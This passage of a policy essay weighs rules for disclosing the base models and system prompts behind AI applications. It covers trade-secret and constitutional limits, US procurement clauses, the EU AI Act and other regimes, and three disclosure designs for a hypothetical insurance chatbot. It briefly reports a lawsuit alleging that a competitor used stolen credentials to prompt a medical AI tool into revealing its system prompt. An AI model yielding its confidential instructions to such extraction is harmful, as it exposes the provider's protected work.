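A court nearly had to answer that question in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*. OpenEvidence, whose AI tool answers medical questions for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway in Massachusetts in February 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to access the tool and then prompting it to reveal its system prompt. In the complaint, quoted in JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, OpenEvidence called the prompt "a proprietary and extremely valuable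 asset". Pathway replied in June that it had seen only public information, and that questioning a product through its public interface is lawful reverse engineering.

Reverse engineering, which means working out how a product is made by studying it, can be a strong defence to a trade-secret claim. The alleged use of stolen credentials weakens that defence here, because someone who lies to get access has not simply bought the product and examined it. An ordinary policyholder who asked the claims chatbot for its instructions would be in a much better position than Pathway.

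OpenEvidence withdrew the case in October 2025, before a judge could decide it, after Pathway was bought by Doximity, a telehealth company that OpenEvidence was also suing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence kept the right to sue again and said it would pursue the allegations in another suit. A week after the withdrawal, it settled with a third competitor, Veracity Health, which left only the case against Doximity. According to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*, Doximity had asked the court in September to dismiss that case and accused OpenEvidence of trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition".

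OpenEvidence also called its prompt the "crown jewels" of its model, but a company suing over a secret has an incentive to say so. A copied prompt may work less well on a competitor's model, since models can respond very differently to the same instructions, as they did in the flight-booking experiment. A competitor would also lack the insurer's guidance pages and tools. If the insurer had chosen its wording by testing 60 versions against 500 old claims, those claims would be more useful to a competitor than the chosen prompt, and the insurer would not have to disclose them under a rule about prompts.

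xAI and Anthropic publish prompts voluntarily, but their example is only weak evidence that application providers would lose little, because most of what these two companies sell is the model. Many custom GPTs are hardly more than a prompt, so anyone who copies the text has copied most of the product. The loss from publication would therefore fall hardest on small companies that have added little else to a rented model.

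### When the government orders disclosure

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as private property for this purpose, as Lawfare explains. Publishing a trade secret destroys its secrecy, so a company could argue that a disclosure law takes its property.

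A company could argue in two ways that a disclosure law takes its property. It could claim that the law amounts to outright seizure, as if the government had built a road across its land, but Hattingh knows of no one who has won a trade-secret case on that basis. More often, companies claim that a regulation goes so far that it amounts to a taking. Courts then weigh the economic harm, the purpose and character of the government's action, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information private when it invested in it.

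xAI has tried both arguments against California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. In March, the federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it while the case continues. The company had argued that differences between datasets matter competitively, but had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or unusually large. Bernal criticised its "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

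Drug companies lost a similar argument in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). An Oregon law requires manufacturers to report the reasons for large price rises, their costs and their profits, and lets the state publish trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The judge who dissented on free speech agreed that the property claim failed, because Oregon's trade-secret law had long contained a public-interest exception and companies could not reasonably expect absolute protection. The trade association, PhRMA (2026), asked the Supreme Court to review the decision and complained that under this reasoning a drug company could never bring such a claim.

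A rule requiring the full text of a prompt would give companies a stronger argument than xAI's, because a competitor could copy the exact wording. But companies rewrite prompts often. If a law applied only to prompts in use six months after it passed, the insurer could decide what to put in its next version knowing that the public would read it, and could hardly claim that it had expected secrecy. Requiring companies to disclose every prompt since 2022 would be much riskier for the government, because they wrote those prompts under the old rules. AB 2013 has this weakness, since it covers models released from 2022 onwards.

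Legislators can avoid the dispute by exempting trade secrets, but the exemption may remove most of what they wanted disclosed. By May 2020, drug manufacturers in Oregon had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, more than four per report. The state has never published anything that a company claimed as a secret. Some of those claims may be valid, but if application providers behaved the same way, many of the disclosed prompts would be redacted.

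### Compelled speech in the United States

The First Amendment limits the government's power both to silence companies and to make them speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use to apply these limits.

| Test | Speech it covers | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most compelled speech that isn't commercial | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |
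| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Varies |
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

A disclosure law's chances in court therefore depend heavily on whether judges regard the disclosure as commercial speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required large social media companies to report to the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court held that these reports were not commercial speech and that the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny. It reasoned that putting contested beliefs into a company policy "does not, by itself, convert expression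 about those beliefs into commercial speech" (quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog). It did not decide whether California could require companies to disclose the text of their terms of service.

By contrast, the same court held in the Oregon case that facts about a particular product's price and costs are commercial speech even outside an advertisement. Bernal relied on that decision in xAI's case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his order, which treats training-data summaries as probably commercial because they help people choose between models. Bernal applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but not a likelihood.

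xAI appealed. It argues that the only interest California put forward was "consumer curiosity", according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). The state replies that facts which help consumers choose a model are "classic commercial speech". The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, as Popular AI reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime.

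A rule requiring the insurer to name its base model should be fairly safe from legal challenge. "This chatbot runs on Larkspur 2" is a fact about a product, like the country of origin on a packet of meat, and courts have upheld origin labels under *Zauderer*. Naming the model does not commit a company to a political position, although a company using a Chinese model might object that the name has become politically charged since Congress started asking about it. A compulsory warning that the model may spread propaganda would be less safe. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that courts have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

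Under *Central Hudson*, the government would also need to explain why the public needs as much detail as the rule requires. It could justify disclosing the model family easily enough. Requiring exact version numbers on a public page would be harder to defend, since policyholders would learn almost nothing from them and a security team could get them privately.

It is harder to predict how courts would treat prompts because their contents vary so much. The insurer's instructions about the online form and payout estimates describe how a service works, and Bernal's reasoning would probably cover them. But a general-purpose chatbot's prompt can contain its owner's views on contested subjects, such as Grok's line about politically incorrect claims. xAI could quote *X Corp.* and argue that putting such views in a prompt doesn't make them commercial.

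The government could plausibly reply that the law in *X Corp.* was different because California chose the sensitive topics and made companies explain where they stood on each. Under a rule requiring companies to publish whatever prompt they already use, the government would not choose any topics. Sokhansanj and Arnold read the decision as suggesting that a state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. However, companies write terms of service for their customers to read, while a prompt is closer to an internal memo, so a court could reasonably rule either way.

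A company would also argue that a summary would serve the public as well as the full text. The government's best reply is that the insurer would write the summary and could leave out the line about phone calls. The government would have a much weaker case if it asked companies to judge whether their own prompts were biased or manipulative. The Ninth Circuit blocked a law that required online services to report on the risks they posed to children, partly because it made businesses "opine on" harmful content.

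The law could still change in companies' favour. Justice Clarence Thomas has written that the Supreme Court "should reconsider *Zauderer*", according to the think tank AEI. But the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes the institute's brief in the appeal, argues for relaxed review of laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. Rules that require reports only to the government may be legally safer for now. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, from Part of the Appeal, concludes from the Oregon case that such reports face strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit only if they require a political or ideological statement.

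### The work of disclosing

Publishing a prompt takes very little work, because the software that sends it to the model can also post it on a web page. Most of the work is checking the prompt first. If a provider changes its prompt 100 times a year, and an engineer and a lawyer spend a combined two hours checking each change, that takes 200 hours a year. A large insurer would barely notice, but for a company of two people it would be about one working hour in eighteen. Both companies would also be slower to fix bad answers, since a fix might have to wait for the lawyer.

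Legislators can exempt small companies. The social media law in *X Corp.* exempted companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue. But AB 2013 has no size threshold. It covers free and paid products, and anyone who substantially modifies a model for public use counts as a developer. A two-person company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for the public therefore has to publish a summary, just as OpenAI does.

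AB 2013 requires a new disclosure when an update materially changes what a system does or how well it performs. If a prompt rule used the same trigger, the provider would have to decide whether each edit was material, which could easily take longer than publishing every edit automatically. Unclear coverage adds to the work. xAI asked whether AB 2013 applies to systems that a company licenses from others, which is how most application providers get their models. Bernal did not answer, because xAI had not shown that it used any licensed systems.

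### Prompts written for show

A disclosure can comply with the rules and still reveal very little. xAI posted a training-data summary the day after it sued California, and said the summary revealed no trade secrets. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. An illustrator trying to find out whether a model was trained on a particular drawing might get a source and some dates to check, but no list of works. The companies can fairly reply that the law required a high-level summary.

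A rule requiring the full text of a prompt leaves less room for vagueness, but companies could still move awkward instructions elsewhere or hide them among pages of good intentions. They might also delete useful ones. Suppose the claims chatbot's prompt contains the line "You have twice told customers that flood damage is covered when it was excluded, so check the exclusions first." The line helps customers, but a customer's lawyer could also quote it in court as an admission. The insurer's lawyer might well want it removed before publication, and the chatbot could start making the mistake again. The insurer could keep the instruction and drop the history, but engineers who know that lawyers and journalists will read every line may stop writing some of the useful ones.

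### Whether anyone reads disclosures

Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of information about training data. That is surely right, but it doesn't establish how many would. Most users in the survey by Neumann and colleagues wanted some transparency about prompts, but far fewer chose the full text. Even a disclosure that people can't miss may not change what they do, as with the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment.

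Hattingh expects researchers and journalists, as well as consumers, to use training-data disclosures. The same is probably true of prompts. If one in 10,000 of the insurer's 200,000 customers read its prompt, 20 people would read it. That might be enough if one of them compared insurers for a consumer magazine, but it would achieve very little if all 20 were only curious.

Hattingh also argues that the public does not need to know in advance why a fact matters, because some risks are discovered only after disclosure, as when scientists find that a listed ingredient is toxic. This argument supports keeping old prompts more than it supports expecting customers to read the current one. If researchers found in 2028 that a common instruction made chatbots wrongly refuse claims, they could search for it in prompts from 2026, if companies had kept them.

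## Who should receive the disclosure

A researcher looking in 2028 for an instruction written in 2026 needs someone to have kept the old prompts, but not to have published them. The hospital with the dosing fault could also have got what it needed in confidence. But the customer with the ruined floor would probably learn about the prompt's line about phone calls only if the insurer had to publish it.

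Existing rules mostly direct information to buyers and regulators, and they cover models far more often than prompts.

### What federal agencies ask AI vendors

The US government already lists system prompts among the things its agencies may request from vendors when they buy large language models. The list is in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo implements an executive order that requires those models to be truthful and politically neutral.

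Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report bad outputs, and a summary "card" describing the model, system or data. A model card normally names the model, so if a federal flood-insurance office bought the claims chatbot, it would probably learn that the model is Larkspur 2. The memo doesn't require agencies to request the exact version.

System prompts fall in a second, optional tier of disclosure. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the prompts that guide a model's answers, especially where information is incomplete or open to interpretation. It can also ask a vendor that didn't train the model, such as the insurer, what the vendor has added, including system prompts, fine-tuning and filters. Neumann and colleagues write that a few jurisdictions already require vendors to disclose system prompts. If they mean rules like this one, "require" is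 too strong, because the agency may never ask.

One provision of the executive order gives companies a reason to disclose prompts anyway. It bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompted those judgements or can readily see them. An instruction that would break this rule if hidden might therefore comply if the vendor showed it to users. The memo doesn't say whether a link to a web page would be enough.

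Vought also tells agencies to avoid, where practical, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as weights, and acknowledges that a reseller can pass on only what the developer is willing to share. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Six weeks after adding this paperwork for AI vendors, Vought scrapped the signed security statements for ordinary software as burdensome.

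### Three versions of one contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs large purchasing contracts for the rest of the government, spent much of 2026 writing a standard AI clause. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required the most disclosure. It would have required contractors to name every AI system they used within 30 days of winning a contract, and to give 30 days' notice of planned changes to that list. On request, they would also have had to provide existing documents on the system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters" and on its known biases, including commercial ones. The line steering customers away from the phone might well have been covered. The government would have kept these documents confidential.

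The same draft treated system prompts submitted on the government's behalf as government data, which the government would own. A contractor that wrote a prompt for the flood-insurance office could arguably have lost ownership of it, in addition to having to show it.

IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (2026) takes the contractors' side, arguing that a contractor's instructions and the agency's files enter the model as one input, and that logs of the model's intermediate steps capture the contractor's methods. The first point overstates the difficulty of separating the instructions from the files, because the contractor's software assembles the input from separate pieces and can log the agency's text without the instructions. The second is harder to answer, because a model's intermediate reasoning can repeat its instructions.

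GSA's June proposal gave contractors more protection. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that it let them withhold proprietary source code, model weights and trade secrets, but still required 30 days' notice before they added, replaced or materially changed a model. Contractors would also have had to name all the language models they used and the companies in each supply-chain role, with a default deadline of 120 days, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

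The June text would also have barred contractors from embedding partisan judgements through system prompts, among other means. The government would have regulated what a prompt contained, yet let the contractor argue that the prompt was a trade secret. An agency that suspected a breach might have had to rely on testing.

Contractors objected that they often didn't have the information either. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors build on other companies' models and can't compel those companies to disclose anything. That is a good reason to excuse a contractor from describing a developer's training data, but not from showing a prompt the contractor wrote itself.

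Inside Government Contracts reports that GSA announced the final clause on 28 September and that the clause took effect on 19 October. GSA adopted it as a "class deviation", which lets the agency change its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause drops the ban on embedding partisan judgements, which removes the June passage about system prompts. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to be accurate and objective.

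Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that agencies can still request documentation and testing methods tied to the neutrality principles. The law firm Wiley adds in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that a contractor must provide guidance and documentation when compliance depends on how the model is configured. A prompt is part of the configuration, but a contractor could probably satisfy this duty by describing the prompt without disclosing its text.

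*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a technology blogger's advice to private buyers, gives the fullest account of the rules on model changes. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old, for 30 days if it is a major version and 15 if it is a minor one. If the contractor identifies a material change that weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful, it must report the change within seven days. Zava points out that the seven days start when the contractor discovers the change, so the agency may hear about it after it has affected users.

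A contractor that rents its model has less control. If the developer retires the model, the contractor has to tell the agency within five business days of hearing about it. Anthropic, for example, told customers on 30 September that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A contractor bound by the clause would have had until 7 October to tell the agency, leaving it at least 54 days to test a replacement. If a developer gave only ten days' notice, the contractor could comply with the clause and still leave the agency almost no time.

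Neither Zava nor Will mentions a general duty to give 30 days' notice of model changes, a duty to list every model, or the June exemption for trade secrets. Vendors who prepared for the June proposal shouldn't assume the clause they sign includes any of these.

The clause does give agencies another way to find out which model they are using. If a system records its routing decisions, the contractor must make a summary of them available, along with the sources the system retrieved. The flood-insurance office could then see if the insurer had sent easy questions to a cheaper model. The government can also run its own tests on the live system, as configured for its users. The March draft also included this right, but the contractor now has to make only "best efforts" to provide the testing tools.

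These terms would help the smaller insurer that licenses the claims chatbot. Zava recommends that private buyers borrow the clause's structure, but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

### Documentation under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the company that trains a model and the company that builds on it. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation that regulators can request. They must also give companies that build on the model a shorter set of documents covering its abilities and limits, acceptable uses, architecture, and the type and origin of its training data. For the public, they must publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

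The insurer could use the shorter set to replace some of the "unknown" entries in its bill of materials. The insurer might not learn much, because the Act protects trade secrets and developers can describe their data in broad terms. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both sets unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The Act doesn't mention system prompts in these duties, but the European Commission's voluntary code of practice does. Developers of the most powerful models who sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a report that includes the system prompt. The report covers the developer's own prompt, not the two pages the insurer wrote.

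For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the company offering them must prepare much more detailed documentation and keep it for ten years. It must explain how it used or modified any pre-trained systems from other companies, which should include the base model, and describe its own system's general logic and main design choices. The Act doesn't specifically list prompts among these requirements, but a regulator could reasonably argue that an application's standing instructions are part of its logic. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

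These rules would not apply to the claims chatbot, because the Act's entry on insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, and the chatbot answers questions about a flooded kitchen. The insurer would have to tell customers that they were talking to an AI, but would not have to disclose the model or the prompt. The rules might apply to the hospital's summarising tool if it counts as a medical device.

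### Public model names in China

In an April 2024 notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China told companies offering generative AI applications to display the name and filing number of the registered model they use, either prominently or on the product's details page. None of these American or European rules requires this. If the insurer offered its chatbot to the public in China, the customer could see that it ran on Larkspur 2.

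The rule weakens the argument that naming a base model in public is impractical. It is weaker evidence that customers benefit, because its main purpose is to enforce a licensing system. The filing number shows that the government has accepted the model for public use, so a missing number may indicate a problem. The notice doesn't have to include an exact version or a prompt, so it would not have helped the hospital identify which summaries to recheck.

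### American state laws

Several recent state laws aim for transparency, but most regulate developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report with each new model, giving its release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act similarly covers safety frameworks and incidents. California's AB 2013, which xAI is challenging, covers training data.

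California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, comes closer to identifying the model behind a particular output. The legislature delayed its start to August 2026. It requires large providers of generative AI to put a hidden label in the images, video and audio their systems produce, with the provider's name and the system's name and version. People can read the label with a free detection tool. But the law does not cover text, and the label could name the application instead of its base model.

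None of these four laws would require the insurer to publish its prompt. A legislator who wanted that would have to write a new duty for application providers, because adding a line to a law about frontier developers would not cover the insurer.

### Facts for doctors about predictive tools

American health regulators tried giving disclosures to the professionals who use AI. Starting in January 2025, the HTI-1 rule required companies that sell certified health-records software to let users see 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied with it. The facts include the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, how representative its training data was, and how well it performed in tests. A doctor looking at a patient's predicted risk of sepsis could check whether the developer had tested the tool on similar patients.

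The list doesn't include a base model's name or a system prompt. Regulators designed it for tools that a company trains for one purpose, and it fits a rented general-purpose model poorly. The test results would have been useful before the hospital bought its faulty summariser, but searching the 31 facts might not have found the 12 applications built on Larkspur 2.

In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider deregulatory package. The requirements had been in effect for less than a year, which is very little time to find out whether doctors used the information or whether it changed which tools hospitals bought.

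### What auditors are entitled to see

Under the EU's AI Act, some high-risk systems, mainly biometric ones, may need approval from an accredited outside body, which can examine the technical documentation, the training data and, in some cases, the model itself. Most providers of other high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so few application providers will have to show anything to an accredited body.

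Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to choose between job candidates must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, which requires neither the model's name nor its prompt. A rejected candidate can see from the summary that selection rates differ, but not why.

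The table sets these rules side by side.

| Rule | Who receives the information | Base model's name | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-04 | Federal agencies buying a model | Usually, on the model card | If the agency asks |
| GSA clause, from October 2026 | Federal agencies | In routing summaries, where the system records them | Not named, though configuration documents may describe it |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Regulators and companies building on the model | Yes | No, except the developer's own under the voluntary code |
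| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly regulators | Probably | Not named |
| Chinese notice of 2024 | The public | Yes, with a filing number | No |
| California SB 53 | The public | Yes, from the developer | No |
| California SB 942 | Anyone who checks an image, video or recording | Only if it is also the system's name | No |
| HTI-1 health-records rule | Doctors and hospitals | Not specifically | No |
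| New York City Local Law 144 | An auditor, with a summary for the public | No | No |

### Three designs for the claims chatbot

A legislator could combine these pieces in many ways, but three designs cover most of the serious options. Under the first, the provider publishes the model, prompt and configuration in full. Under the second, the provider publishes the model's name and files its prompts with a regulator. Under the third, the provider keeps dated records and produces them when someone with the right to see them asks. For the claims chatbot, the three designs would work roughly as follows.

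| Situation | Full publication | Public name, prompts filed | Records on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer wonders why the chatbot recommends the online form | Can read the instruction | Sees only "Larkspur 2" | Sees nothing, but can complain |
| The smaller insurer is deciding whether to license the chatbot | Can read the prompt before signing | Knows the model and has to ask for the rest | Can make access a condition of the contract |
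| An investigator asks about one day last March | Needs an archive of old versions | Has the prompt if the filings were up to date | Gets the exact version if the records are honest |
| A cheat wants the fraud threshold | Can't see it if the insurer blacked it out | Can't see it | Can't see it |

### Publishing everything

Under full publication, the insurer would put the model's name, its two-page prompt, the guidance page and the list of tools on its website. It would black out the fraud threshold and keep old versions below the current one.

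Public disclosure is the only one of the three designs that directly helps the customer with the kitchen floor. It also doesn't depend on a regulator having the time or desire to look, because journalists and consumer groups could check the prompts themselves.

They may well ignore an ordinary insurer, which would bear the costs of publication even if nobody read the page. Requiring full publication is also the design most likely to be challenged in court.

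The case is stronger for chatbots that governments offer to the public. An agency that writes its own prompt has no competitors, and citizens have a good claim to know what instructions their government gives a system that answers questions about benefits or taxes. The agency can publish the prompt voluntarily, so nobody is compelling a company to speak. If a contractor writes the prompt, the agency would need to secure the right to publish it in the contract. GSA's March draft would have helped by making such prompts government property.

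### A public model name and a confidential prompt

In the second design, the chatbot's help page would include the line "This service uses Larkspur 2", and the insurance regulator would hold the prompt. The public half resembles the Chinese notice, and the confidential half resembles the EU's documentation for high-risk systems. Naming the model is a very small burden. Keeping the prompt from the public protects the fraud rules and most of the trade secrets.

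A regulator could also compare prompts across companies, which individual customers can't do. If 300 insurers filed theirs in a searchable format, an official could search them for instructions about phone calls in an afternoon and ask the insurers with the worst ones to explain them. The regulator could order an insurer to change an instruction, while a customer who found it could only complain or leave.

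If 5,000 application providers each changed their prompts 100 times a year and filed every change with a regulator, the regulator would receive half a million filings. Reading each one for ten minutes would keep more than 40 people busy full time. In practice, it would store most of them unread and search them after a complaint. Annual filing would mean fewer filings but would miss most changes, including bursts of edits like xAI's changes to Grok in July 2025.

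It may also be unclear which regulator should hold the prompts. An insurer already has a regulator that understands claims handling. The company behind a travel-planning chatbot may have none, and a general AI regulator would know less about each business. A central store of prompts from thousands of companies would also attract thieves. Providers could avoid that risk by filing sealed commitments instead of the text, but then the regulator couldn't search the prompts for instructions about phone calls.

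This design also gives customers the less useful half of the disclosure, the model's name. Knowing that the chatbot runs on Larkspur 2 doesn't help anyone judge whether the online form is really quicker.

### Records produced on demand

Under the third design, the insurer would keep a log instead of filing or publishing anything. It would record the model version, prompt and configuration whenever one of them changed, and show the relevant entries to a regulator, a court or a customer with a contractual right to see them. The rule for internet-connected cars and the interim duty that Friedman and Leiserson propose both work this way. ETSI's standard recommends a similar log of prompt changes. In June, Letson and colleagues were already advising companies to document how they configure models for government customers.

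The records are small. A hundred versions a year of a 12,000-character prompt take up about 1.2 megabytes, less than many phone photographs. Edits can go live without a lawyer approving each one. Because outsiders don't normally see the prompt, engineers have less reason to remove a frank but useful line such as the one about past mistakes with flood damage.

This design suits investigations best. Suppose the customer with the ruined floor followed the chatbot's advice, used the online form, and missed a deadline because the form failed. An ombudsman handling the complaint could ask for the prompt, the guidance page and the model version from that day. A regulator's annual filing might describe the system as it was in a different month.

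Disclosure on request works only if somebody asks. A customer has no reason to complain about an instruction that worked smoothly and saved the insurer a phone call. Random inspections would help, but probably not much. If a regulator inspected one provider in 50 each year, a provider would have about a 90% chance of going five years without an inspection, and a company willing to mistreat its customers might accept those odds.

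A company under investigation could also rewrite its records or claim to have lost them. Sealed commitments in a public log would make rewriting detectable, and the law could treat missing records as their own violation. Neither measure is expensive, and without them an investigator would have to rely on the company's honesty.

Business buyers would have to negotiate their own access under this design. A federal agency can insist on GSA's clause, but the vendor may offer the smaller insurer only its standard contract, just as small agencies couldn't get software bills of materials by asking. A law could give every business customer a minimum right to the model's name, notice of changes, and the parts of the prompt that affect its own users. The smaller insurer would then learn about the phone calls before its customers did, and could ask the vendor to delete the line from the prompt.
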